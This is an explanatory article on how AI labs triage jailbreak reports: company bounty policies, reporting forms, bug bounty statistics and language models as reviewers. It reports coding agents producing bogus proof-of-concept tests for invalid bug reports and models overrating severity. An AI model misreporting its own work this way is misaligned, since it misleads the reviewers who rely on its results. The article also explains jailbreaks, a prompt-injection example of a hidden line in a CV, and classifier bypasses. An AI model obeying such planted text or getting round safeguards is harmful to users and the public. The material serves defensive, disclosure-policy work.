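# How AI labs should triage jailbreak reports that are noisy and hard to reproduce

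## What a jailbreak report is and what triage must decide

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to do something its developer meant it to refuse. Outsiders find many jailbreaks. Some post them on social media, and others send the developer a jailbreak report, which is a claim that a particular model, prompted in a particular way, will produce a particular kind of harmful output. Triage means routing incoming reports to the right people, checking them, ranking them and deciding what to do about them. Software companies have triaged reports of security holes for decades, and AI labs have adopted much of their vocabulary.

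Triage is hard because many reports are wrong, trivial or copies of earlier ones, and many of the valid ones describe a jailbreak that works only some of the time. If a lab tries the prompt once and the model refuses, that is only weak evidence that the jailbreak doesn't work.

Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and some also run safety classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor a model's inputs or outputs and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of its Claude models, that it deliberately tunes its classifiers to block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin. Jailbreaks therefore differ in severity. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifiers only within this margin, while a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour. Labs worry most about universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work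 across a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5 when it wrote the post, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple, public techniques.

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get round the model's rules. People often confuse this with prompt injection, in which a third party plants text that makes someone else's AI agent act against its user. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example of prompt injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter asks a model to score a pile of CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in his CV telling the model to approve him. The recruiter did nothing unusual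 and is the victim.

Both are behavioural flaws, or faults in what a model says or does. A hole in the lab's website that lets a stranger read other customers' chats is an ordinary software bug. Reports of either kind may arrive through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for valid reports, or through a vulnerability disclosure programme, which accepts reports under stated rules but doesn't pay for them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that build AI products and found that 40% had a bounty, about 16% had an unpaid programme, and 36% had no public channel.

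### One report, from arrival to fix

Suppose a researcher tells a lab that she has found a way of framing requests that makes its chatbot write attack code it should refuse to write. She says it works about three times in ten, and she attaches two screenshots. Real jailbreak reports present difficulties like these.

The lab first gives her report a number and confirms that it has arrived. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* relays advice from the UK's cyber and AI security agencies that reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example by using unique IDs. The agencies also warn that triage can carry significant overheads. Her screenshots do not show which version of the model she used, or whether she reached it through the website or a developer's interface, which is a common gap. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026)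 compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. It found that developers need the model, the version, the access channel and the user's location, but most forms ask only for the model's name. Only two ask whether the reporter has already gone public or is about to, which the people who receive reports consider critical for setting priorities. Longer forms would help but would also put reporters off. The surveyed forms range from 7 to 53 fields.

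Someone then has to send the report to the right team. The reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a person with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the third question takes the report out of the ordinary process, since even possessing the evidence can be a crime. For the invented report, the answers are no, yes and no. It should go to the staff who handle misuse of the model for hacking, but it could easily land with the security team that guards the lab's own servers. That team would be right to say the report is not its problem, since nobody has attacked those servers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers often give outsiders no clear way to reach the right team, and that they themselves have had to go through personal contacts.

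Suppose the report does reach the right desk, and nobody there has seen the technique before. A well-written report used to be a fair sign that its author had found something. According to *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey of software security, AI-written submissions have made that sign less reliable, and it is now hard to tell whether a well-structured report corresponds to an actual flaw. So the staff test the jailbreak themselves. The researcher has claimed a success rate, the share of attempts on which a jailbreak works under stated conditions. The chatbot refuses the first five times, which proves little, because a jailbreak that works three times in ten will fail five times in a row about once in six. On the ninth attempt, the chatbot complies. A grader, which can be a person or another model, now has to judge whether the code would actually help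 an attacker or only looks alarming.

Severity is how much harm the flaw could do, given what attackers can already do without it. Anthropic has published a draft scale for hacking-related jailbreaks that scores four things: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could get it. If the technique adds nothing to existing tools, scoring stops. So the researcher's jailbreak, though real, hardly matters if weaker, freely available models write the same code on request.

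The lab now owes her a reply, and "response time" can refer to three moments. Acknowledgement is when the lab confirms receipt, decision is when it settles whether the report is valid and how severe the flaw is, and mitigation is when it reduces or blocks the flaw. These moments can be far apart. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response, which was an acknowledgement without a decision. If the invented researcher wants to publish, she and the lab may agree on an embargo, a period in which she keeps the flaw private while the lab works on a fix.

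For her report, mitigation means training the model further or adjusting a classifier, then rerunning the same attempts to see whether the success rate has fallen.

Triage can go wrong in two ways. False rejection is closing a report of a real and serious flaw as invalid or unimportant, as the lab would have done if it had given up after five refusals. False acceptance is treating an invalid or harmless report as real and serious, as when a grader mistakes broken code for a working attack. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes both errors. Some reports look damning but reveal no flaw, and they erode public trust in a sound system. A company can also reject a valid report by insisting, based on statistics that no outsider can check, that its system is operating within normal limits. A lab that demands stronger proof will accept fewer bad reports but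 reject more good ones. Only more or better checking reduces both errors, and it takes staff time away from other reports.

### How a behavioural flaw differs from a software bug

The most obvious difference is that the same input can give different outputs. A language model typically picks each piece of text at random, weighted by probability, so the same prompt can get a refusal now and a full answer a minute later. Cattell and colleagues note that such models lack distinct exploited and unexploited states, which makes them hard to judge.

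Software bugs can be hard to reproduce too. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) covers 334 reports of crashes in the core of Windows, with four replays of each. Reviewers accepted 276, and a single replay picked at random would have reproduced the crash for only about 89% of those. In *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025), people working only from the initial report could directly reproduce just 28.0% of a sample of known vulnerabilities. But further work on the report fixed many of those failures, which suggests that details were missing, and a lab can often fill those in by asking the reporter. With a model, an attempt to reproduce the behavior can fail even when the report is complete. Five of the companies whose policies Piao and colleagues read gave lack of reproducibility as a reason for excluding AI flaws. That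 is an understandable filter against nonsense, but applied strictly it would also exclude the invented researcher's report, which is true.

It is also often unclear what the model was supposed to do. Someone who finds a way to read another customer's files doesn't have to argue about whether the company intended it. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design, but they note that intent is hard to define and test. Machine-learning systems are also expected to make some mistakes. They give the example of a spam filter, where a vendor learns almost nothing from one junk message that slips through but can learn from a reliable method of getting past the filter. Other failures are unacceptable even once. Triage staff have to judge case by case where a jailbreak falls between these extremes.

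Labs can reduce doubt about what they intend to block by writing it down. Anthropic has done so for Fable 5's hacking-related classifiers, sorting requests into four groups from prohibited to benign, with examples of each. But as a safety margin, it also blocks a large fraction of the requests it considers low-risk. A reporter can therefore prove that she bypassed the classifier, yet have found only a minor jailbreak because she obtained nothing the lab was really trying to withhold.

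A third difference is that a jailbreak may have no complete fix. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a database through something like a web form, by writing queries that keep data and instructions apart. David C argues that a language model doesn't separate the two internally, so prompt injection may never be fully fixed. The usual remedy for a jailbreak, retraining or a new classifier, also reduces the success rate without necessarily bringing it to zero. When OpenAI (2023) opened its first bug bounty that April, it excluded model-safety issues because, according to the programme's page as quoted by TechTarget, they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The later OpenAI safety bounty still excludes general jailbreaks, though the company runs private campaigns on certain harms.

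Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that such fixes need not be slow, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. A case from June 2026 partly supports them. Researchers at Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic tested the claim, concluded that weaker models could do everything the technique had unlocked, and still trained a new classifier, all in under three weeks. By the company's own figures, the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. A single technique can evidently be blocked quickly, though Anthropic also says in its post that making any model fully robust is probably impossible. Because a fix can lead to more flags on ordinary users' harmless requests, accepting a false report can do much more harm than wasting reviewers' time.

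Finally, the system may change between the report and the check. Cattell and colleagues observe that most consumer models run on the developer's servers, that users cannot see which version they are using, and that a problem can no longer be reproduced once the company has fixed it. Developers may also be retraining the model in the meantime, and Anthropic warns that its classifiers may change in response to feedback. If a prompt worked on Monday and is refused on Thursday, it might be that the jailbreak never worked, that it works only sometimes, that someone fixed it in between, or that the reporter was using a different product. The lab can find out more easily than the reporter can, provided it kept a record of what was running on Monday.

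### The case against a special process

Some people think these differences don't call for new procedures. On an outcome-based view, whether an attacker violated a security goal, such as keeping customers' data private, matters much more than how the failure happened. In Piao and colleagues' account, a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it works through a database query or a language model, and the company should pay to fix it either way. The new thing about AI, on this view, is that people expect it to prevent more harm, whereas they don't usually blame the maker of a spell-checker for improving the spelling in an abusive letter.

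Company practice fits the view fairly well. When policies defined an AI flaw by the security goal at stake, they counted it as eligible 91% of the time. They counted jailbreaks as eligible in 3 of 11 mentions. The maker of Cursor, a coding tool, has patched a prompt injection that let attackers run their own code, although its policy never mentions AI flaws. Piao and colleagues also count the 82% of companies without AI-specific rules as apparently following the view, which seems generous, since more than a third of the whole sample has no channel for reports of any kind. They acknowledge that the companies most active in inviting AI reports include those that process the most vulnerabilities, such as Microsoft and Google.

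The outcome-based view is probably right for prompt injection that leaks data or runs code, and an ordinary bug bounty can rank and pay for those findings. It helps less when the outcome is a page of text in the user's own session, because whether any harm was done then depends on how dangerous the text is, which is what's in dispute. Triage based on outcomes must also still decide how many times to run a prompt before concluding that it doesn't produce a harmful one. The view is still a good guide to severity, and Anthropic's draft scale already leans that way by rating an ingenious technique as informational if it gives attackers nothing new.

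### Kinds of evidence

Most of the evidence on how to do triage well covers only part of the job. Published policies show what labs accept and promise, which may not be what they do. Software bug bounties have long records of how many reports prove valid and how often reviewers err, and software projects have seen how incoming reports change once AI can write them. Software reviewers less often face intermittent flaws, though. Repeated tests of models can show how many attempts a fair check needs, and studies of graders can show how often a person or a model misjudges the result. Public trials and disputed cases come closest to actual triage, but there are few of them and most accounts come from interested parties. Cost models can turn error rates into advice about where to spend reviewers' time, but the advice is only as reliable as those rates. Data on response times can show what speed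 is achievable if it is clear whether they measure time to acknowledgement, decision or mitigation.

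## Lab policies: which reports are accepted and where they go

Most companies that build AI products have never said publicly whether they want to hear about jailbreaks. The widest count comes from Piao and colleagues, who studied 264 companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market-research firm. They searched company websites, bug bounty platforms and the wider web for each company's reporting rules. They found rules or at least a contact address for 168 companies and nothing for the other 96 (36%). Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that make the underlying models, about half mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no channel for reports.

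### What companies accept

The researchers noted every kind of AI flaw that those 48 companies named in their rules, and whether the company accepted reports of it. That gave 140 mentions, 94 of them in scope. These are the counts for seven kinds of flaw:

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Getting round permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model by querying it | 9 | 1 |
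| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

The bottom three rows account for more than half of the study's 46 exclusions. Companies readily accept reports of a flaw when someone, including the company itself, stands to lose something. Google, for example, says it is interested in model copying because models often contain sensitive intellectual property. Companies are much less willing to accept a report that shows only text the model shouldn't have written.

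The 27% figure is based on only eleven companies, though, and if one more of them had accepted jailbreaks, it would have been 36%. Even if the eleven were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 6% to 61%. The sample is also skewed towards companies that happened to mention jailbreaks, and the study gives a travel site with a chatbot the same weight as OpenAI. The low figure is believable mainly because the largest labs' current rules are consistent with it.

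Companies gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws in general. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, four accepted the risk as low, and two said they couldn't patch the problem. Five cited reproducibility, including Meta, which excludes flaws that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Read literally, that would rule out the invented researcher's jailbreak. Impact is a fairer criterion, but a company can judge it only by reading the report, and excluding all AI flaws means judging their impact before reading the reports. A company may also want to know about a flaw it can't patch, so that it can watch for people using it. Of the nine companies that Piao and colleagues rated most supportive of AI reports, five make exceptions to their exclusions for demonstrable harm, and four make them for flaws that come with a reproducible or otherwise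 strong demonstration.

Policies are weak evidence of what companies do with the reports they get. Another 115 companies had a channel but said nothing about AI flaws, and they may accept them anyway, as Cursor did with its prompt injection. Ten run private programmes whose terms outsiders can't read. Eight, including OpenAI at the time, sent AI reports to a separate address or form. Piao and colleagues say future work should find out which department reads them. The study also stops in August 2025, and companies revise their rules often. The researchers logged 205 AI-related changes at 46 companies since 2018.

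### Where a jailbreak report goes now

OpenAI has three programmes for different kinds of harm. Ordinary security vulnerabilities go to the Security Bug Bounty. In March, OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty for AI-specific abuse that doesn't count as a security vulnerability. It covers prompt injections that hijack someone else's AI agent at least half the time, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways to bypass account restrictions. Staff from both programmes triage the reports and may transfer them between the two, so a report shouldn't be closed just because the researcher sent it to the wrong one.

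OpenAI's safety programme excludes jailbreaks, even serious ones. Its examples of what it doesn't want are rude language and information that anyone could find with a search engine, which few people would object to excluding. The only exception is a clause under which OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case, if they offer a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A reporter might struggle to meet the second condition, because OpenAI's original objection to jailbreak reports was that nobody can fix these flaws one at a time.

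OpenAI (2026) runs a private bounty for biological risks, which it turned from a temporary campaign into an ongoing programme in July. It pays $50,000, double the earlier reward, for a universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed challenge. Researchers apply, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). For the version that opened in April, OpenAI asked for a single prompt that would get answers to all five of its biosafety questions from an empty chat without setting off moderation (*GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). A fixed challenge spares staff much of the debate over how broad a jailbreak is, but a technique that works on only four of the five questions earns a discretionary award at most.

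Anthropic has moved its unpaid disclosure programme into a public bounty, which covers its infrastructure and code. Its May 2026 rules exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which Anthropic asks people to report by email to a separate address, with enough detail for staff to replicate the problem. The company promises bounty reporters legal protection and an acknowledgement, but doesn't make clear whether people who email the other address get either. A researcher could also easily use an outdated address, since Anthropic gave a different one for these reports in 2024.

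Since the summer of 2026 Anthropic has also run an open programme for hacking-related jailbreaks in Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it pays nothing, but anyone can submit without signing an NDA. Reporters may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic isn't interested in ways to reveal the model's system prompt (its standing instructions), because it publishes those itself. It is drafting its severity scale partly so that developers can agree on which findings to deal with first. Anthropic also says it is creating a team to monitor the main submission channels around the clock.

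Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons is by invitation only. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), the company offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak and said it restricted entry partly so that reviewers could give timely feedback. It later began accepting reports from people who had come across universal jailbreaks for biological threats on social media or other public sites. These people didn't discover the jailbreaks themselves, but the lab learns from their reports that attackers could find the techniques too.

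Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure made Anthropic more open about hacking than about biology. Anthropic set up the open programme just after a reported hacking jailbreak had led the US government to restrict Fable 5. That pressure probably explains the timing, but the two fields also differ. Anthropic points out that security researchers have long held that finding and responsibly publishing software flaws helps defenders more than attackers. It is hard to make the same case for bioweapon instructions, because there is no equivalent of a software update for the people the weapon would harm.

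Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their bounties, though Google accepts some attacks that use prompts. According to Longpre and colleagues, it defines four kinds and accepts three, and it sends complaints about content elsewhere. In the policy that Piao and colleagues read, Google says that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Google also prefers to rely on the reporting buttons in its products because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who quote this reason, reply that some fixes are quick.

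They also tried Google's two reporting buttons. One is a thumbs-down with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", which gave them no confirmation and no way to track the report. The other is a legal complaint form, on which Google warns that it may take no action. Neither had a place to describe a method rather than one bad answer, so Google might mistake a report of a universal jailbreak for a complaint from one unhappy user. Google's reasons don't justify this. If fixes take years, Google has grounds for not promising a payment per jailbreak, but its staff could still read the reports. The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session works for an insulting poem, but not for attack code that the user can run against somebody else.

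In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers' safety practices, found that Meta limited its bounties to privacy and security issues, such as extracting a model's training data. By August 2026 SpaceXAI's bounty excluded model issues and referred them to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper had used that address for the report that got only an automated reply.

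The invented researcher, whose jailbreak makes a chatbot write attack code, would get a different response from each company. Anthropic would review her report if the chatbot was Fable 5, OpenAI would probably turn it down, and at Google she would have to use the thumbs-down button. If she had found the jailbreak in some other company's app, she might not know whose model it ran on. Piao and colleagues recommend that app makers either forward such reports to the model's developer or say which AI services they use and where to report flaws in them.

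Differences in payouts could also distort where reports are sent. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the new maximum is for exceptional security flaws. It is more than three times what OpenAI pays for a universal biology jailbreak, so someone who finds a behavioural flaw has a reason to describe it as a security flaw if she can.

### How one form sorts a report

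Someone whose jailbreak works on several companies' models has to report it to each company separately. Longpre and colleagues built their reporting tool, FLARE-AI, so that one form could serve them all. The 49 experts they consulted in the summer of 2025 came from 32 organisations, and nine worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of the 12 existing systems in the survey, eight coordinate with other organisations, three let reporters stay anonymous and only one offers guidance on child sexual abuse material. Some of this is already out of date because Anthropic has closed the programme whose form they examined.

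FLARE-AI begins with the three yes-or-no questions described earlier. It directs anyone reporting child sexual abuse material to the proper authorities. For other reports, it uses the answers about actual harm and malicious use to sort them into four groups: real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards. The invented researcher's report would count as a vulnerability.

The reporter then identifies the affected system, choosing "unknown" for anything she can't tell. After that, the form shows only the questions relevant to her kind of report, such as what access an attacker would need. It also shows the usage policies of the product she named, so she can say which rule the output breaks. She picks the likely harms from a list, describes the flaw in her own words, and rates its severity separately for individuals and for society. She can attach evidence and say whether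 and when she intends to publish. Only six answers are required, though she can fill in up to 30 fields.

At the end, the tool saves the reporter's answers in a machine-readable file and suggests where to send it. It suggests the developer of any model she names. If she reports a security flaw, it also suggests the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and software companies handle vulnerabilities. If harm has already happened, it adds public incident databases. She chooses which recipients get the file. A lab could use the same answers to route the report to its security, privacy, safeguards or user-support team before anyone reads it.

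For a jailbreak that works only some of the time, a few of these fields matter much more than the rest. Staff need the model and version to know what to test, and the access channel because a chat website may have filters that the developer's interface lacks. A session identifier lets them find the original conversation in their logs and confirm that the model gave the answer, even if they can't reproduce it. Evidence of repetition, such as three successes in ten identical attempts, helps them estimate how many times to try. But FLARE-AI makes the session identifier, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the statistics optional, so a reporter can fill in every required field after seeing the jailbreak work only once. A lab could easily improve on this by asking everyone who reports a jailbreak for the number of attempts and successes.

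Security researchers consulted on the design also warned that near-identical reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system. They suggested using software to compare reports by meaning, since a search for exact matches would miss these near-duplicates.

Nobody knows yet whether the tool speeds up triage. When Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released it in July, they wrote in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that it was still a demonstration and delivered reports to only a few organisations. The consultation is good evidence of what recipients want to know, but Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to test whether that information makes triage more efficient.

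### Secrecy, self-grading and a clearing house

Reporters and labs may also disagree about who else can learn of a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to the NDAs on OpenAI's and Anthropic's private programmes. OpenAI's covers every prompt, output, finding and message, and Anthropic's forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. Under the older custom in software, a reporter kept quiet for a few months while the company worked on a fix, but could privately warn other affected companies, and could publish afterwards. The labs' NDAs last indefinitely. They also leave it unclear whether a participant may tell a second lab that the same jailbreak works on its model, so that lab may never receive a report to triage.

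Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that labs have a good reason for some secrecy, since criminals could use a published jailbreak before the lab has blocked it. But the software custom is hard to borrow because a jailbreak may have no complete fix, so an embargo that lasts until the lab has fixed it might never properly end. They would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, and let researchers describe their work in general terms once the lab has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed. They also want exceptions for telling governments and other affected labs. Warning another affected lab privately seems to carry little danger, and Anthropic already allows it for hacking jailbreaks.

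Their other main complaint is that labs grade the reports themselves, often against unpublished criteria. A lab that likes to advertise how well its safeguards survive outside testing has a reason to grade reports low. They write that labs listen to findings from FAR.AI, a non-profit run by Gleave that tests models for several developers, but dispute how severe the findings are and don't guarantee to act on them. They add that a lab may avoid even acknowledging a report, because a written record of a known risk could help someone sue it for negligence. All of this is plausible, but they don't count how many reports labs graded too low, and people who find jailbreaks have their own reasons to rate them as severe.

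Under one proposal, labs would publish criteria detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, and ideally let reporters appeal to such an expert. A lab could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the case in published statistics. This would work well for hacking, where Anthropic has already published a draft. In biology, a detailed list of what counts as dangerous help might itself be useful to an attacker, so labs might have to show the full version only to vetted experts.

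In the longer run, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would accept jailbreak reports about any lab's models year-round. It would vet submitters and grade each jailbreak against a single standard, with outside specialists checking the outputs. It would then notify all affected labs and the relevant government bodies at once, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the researcher publish and pay her from lab contributions. It would also release figures on how common and severe jailbreaks were and how long each lab took to fix them. The precedent is the CERT Coordination Center, which has taken reports of software flaws and coordinated fixes between companies since 1988.

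With a clearing house, a jailbreak that works on four labs' models would need only one report and one judgement of severity, and no lab would judge the severity of its own flaws. But the clearing house would hold a collection of working jailbreaks, and Longpre and colleagues warn that any central store of unfixed flaws is a potential target for attackers. FLARE-AI avoids this by not storing reports. A clearing house would also need the labs' help when a jailbreak was hard to reproduce. If it tried a researcher's prompt ten times and got ten refusals, it would have to ask the lab what had changed.

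## Software bug bounty records: valid reports, rejected reports and reviewer error

AI labs publish little about how many jailbreak reports they reject, and less about how many they reject wrongly. Software bug bounties are much better documented. Much of the record comes from HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organisations and lets them publish reports afterwards. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, collected 9,942 published HackerOne reports from 316 programmes. Reviewers had accepted 8,542 as valid and rejected 1,400.

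### What a rejection can mean

When a company closes a HackerOne report, it assigns a status. "Resolved" means the flaw was real and the company fixed it. "Informative" means the report was useful but called for no action, "not applicable" means it showed no reproducible problem, and "spam" means it was junk. Zheng and colleagues divide rejections, including duplicates, into 15 types, 12 of which are varieties of "informative". Some concern the facts, such as false alarms and problems that staff couldn't reproduce. Others concern responsibility, such as flaws in another company's software. The rest are judgement calls in which the reporter was right, but the reviewer thought the risk was too low or the behaviour was a deliberate trade-off between security and convenience.

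Only some rejections mean that the reporter was wrong. A lab could close the invented researcher's report as unreproducible because the model refused five times, as low risk because weaker models write the same attack code, or as out of scope because most companies' rules exclude it. Only the first would be a mistake about the facts, but a lab that files all three under "invalid" can't later count such mistakes.

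The taxonomy is too narrow to use for jailbreak reports. Zheng and colleagues built it from reports of one kind of flaw, information disclosure, which made up 9.4% of their collection. Several of its types, such as harmless exposure of file paths or version numbers, don't apply to other kinds of flaw. A taxonomy for jailbreaks would have to start from rejected jailbreak reports, which the labs have.

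Shafigh and colleagues (2021) studied 1,028 published invalid reports. The most common reason for rejection was being out of scope, usually because of the type of vulnerability, followed by being a false positive. A clear list of unwanted findings should therefore prevent many bad reports. HackerOne keeps a standard list for all its programmes, and findings on it count as invalid except in rare cases where the reporter demonstrates clear security impact. Labs that exclude jailbreaks could keep a similar list with the same exception.

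### Published reports and the full inflow

Triage teams receive a much lower share of valid reports than the roughly 86% in the set that Zheng and colleagues collected. According to HackerOne's *Improving Signal Over 10,000 Bugs*, from 2015, only 14% of incoming reports led to a fix before the platform began scoring its reporters. Another 33% were either duplicates of fixed flaws or problems the company chose not to fix, and the remaining 53% were invalid. HackerOne put the share leading to a fix at 7% for Google's own programme, 5% for Facebook's and 4% for GitHub's.

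Bugcrowd's *The State of Bug Bounty* (2015) gives similar figures for a rival platform. Of 37,227 submissions over two and a half years, 7,958 (about 21%) were valid and new. In programmes open to anyone, 18% were valid, 39.5% were duplicates and 34.5% were invalid. Invitation-only programmes had twice the share of valid reports, but 26.3% of their submissions were still invalid. These figures are more than ten years old, and AI has since changed the mix of reports. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, writes on daniel.haxx.se that reports are now much better than they used to be.

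The published sample looks so good mainly because companies choose what goes into it. Penn State's *IST researchers aim to help companies fortify cyber defenses* describes a 2015 study in which Zhao, Grossklags and Liu compared HackerOne with Wooyun, a Chinese platform. HackerOne lets the company decide whether to disclose a report. Anyone could report a flaw in almost any organisation's website to Wooyun, which published the report if the organisation failed to deal with it within 45 days. Wooyun's archive would therefore include flaws that organisations ignored, which companies on HackerOne can keep private.

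The published reports are also a small sample. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* counts 84,900 valid reports in the year to June 2025, ten times as many as Zheng and colleagues have from the platform's whole history. Companies have little reason to publish ordinary invalid reports, so those in the collection are probably more borderline than most, which would make them harder for a human or machine reviewer to judge.

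### Language models as reviewers

Zheng and colleagues tested whether language models could do the reviewers' job. They gave GPT-5 the text of each report, without examples, and asked only whether the report was valid. On a test set of 1,989 reports, GPT-5 agreed with the human reviewers 82% of the time, compared with about 86% for accepting every report.

The test set contained roughly 1,709 valid reports and 280 invalid ones. GPT-5 rejected about 77 of the invalid reports (28%) and about 150 of the valid ones, so about two thirds of its rejections were wrong. DeepSeek rejected 44% of the invalid reports and 15% of the valid ones. RoBERTa, a much older and smaller model that the researchers trained on the rest of the collection, did best. It agreed with the reviewers 88% of the time but still accepted more than half of the invalid reports.

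These scores would look very different in a real inbox. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive, excluding duplicates, and 340 are valid, which is about the ratio in Bugcrowd's public programmes. If GPT-5 made errors at the same rates, it would accept 310 valid reports and 479 invalid ones, and its overall accuracy would fall from 82% to 49%. But its rejections would become more reliable, since only 30 of the 211 reports it rejected would be valid, or about one in seven. The model would therefore be useless for deciding which reports to believe, but it might be tolerable for choosing which to read last. This calculation is rough because the error rates come from published reports, which leave out ordinary junk that might be easier to catch.

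GPT-5 judged reports much more accurately when it was given reviewers' decisions on similar cases. For each information-disclosure report, software retrieved up to three similar past reports, along with the reviewers' reasons for any rejections. The share of invalid reports that GPT-5 caught rose from 29% to 86%, and it still accepted 89% of the valid ones. Its overall accuracy rose from 78% to 89%, higher than if it had accepted every report. Giving it the company's list of in-scope products instead lowered its accuracy to 70%.

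Zheng and colleagues credit the taxonomy, but they never tested the retrieved reports without it, so those examples may account for most of the result. In the case they present as a success, the software found the report that the new one cited, which is closer to looking up a precedent than to judging a claim. The software could still be useful to a lab that kept a searchable record of past jailbreak reports, decisions and reasons, but it would help much less with a new technique.

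Nobody seems to have rerun this test with newer models, but related evidence suggests they are better at checking technical claims. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, models judged 30 valid crash reports and 30 that the researchers had falsified, for instance by blaming the wrong defect. Each model answered 270 queries on each set, and all of them accepted the valid reports every time. GPT-6 Sol rejected the false reports every time, and Claude Opus 5 rejected them in all but four of its 270 queries. But these models were checking an explanation against crash evidence. Bounty reviewers also have to judge whether a finding is in scope and whether it matters, and GPT-5 often misjudged plausible reports that were out of scope.

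If a lab has an AI agent test a report instead of just reading it, the agent may produce a bogus test for an invalid report. In *AnyPoC*, a 2026 paper on software bugs, coding agents were given bug reports and asked for either a working test that triggered the bug or a statement that this was impossible. In 96 attempts at invalid reports, Claude Code running Opus 4.5 said a test was impossible only four times and produced a bogus test the other 92 times. With added checks, the same model rejected the report in 82 of 96 attempts and produced 44% more working tests for valid reports.

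The same thing could easily happen with jailbreaks. If a lab asks an agent to reproduce one, the agent might alter the prompt until something works, and so demonstrate a different jailbreak from the one reported. In the Windows study, an agent acting as judge accepted five false explanations, and each time it pointed to a real defect that the report hadn't mentioned. Such a discovery is useful, but the lab should log it separately and not credit it to the original report.

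Models also tend to exaggerate how serious a flaw is. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, gave eight models 240 reports from Huntr, a bounty platform for open-source software, and asked them to score severity from 0 to 10. The best combination of model and prompt put 49.6% of reports in the right band, while always answering "medium" would have been right for 39.2%. Every combination overrated at least 45% of the reports. With an example in the prompt, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. Feng and colleagues offer the good explanation that one plausible route to serious harm is enough for a high score, but a low score needs evidence that no such route exists, which reports rarely supply.

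Those eight models were already old, but Claude Opus 5.5 made a similar error in a small follow-up. One report showed that changing an account's email address required no password. The model reasoned that an attacker could take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. When the researchers reorganised the report to separate what the reporter had shown from what she claimed, the score fell to 4.2. The official scores for this flaw were 8.1 on Huntr and 3.5 in the US government's vulnerability database, so the correct score is also uncertain. Reviewers of jailbreak reports can easily make the same mistake, going from "the model answered" to "anyone could now do this". A form with separate boxes for the output obtained and the harm feared would help.

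### Does a reporter's reputation sway reviewers?

All these accuracy figures treat the human reviewer's decision as correct. To check those decisions for bias, Zheng and colleagues used software to find 259 pairs of reports that described almost the same flaw but had different outcomes. The reporter with the higher HackerOne reputation got the better outcome in 155 pairs (60%), and the reporter with the lower reputation did in 66. The two reputations were equal in the other 38. Excluding those ties, the higher-reputation reporter got the better outcome about 70% of the time.

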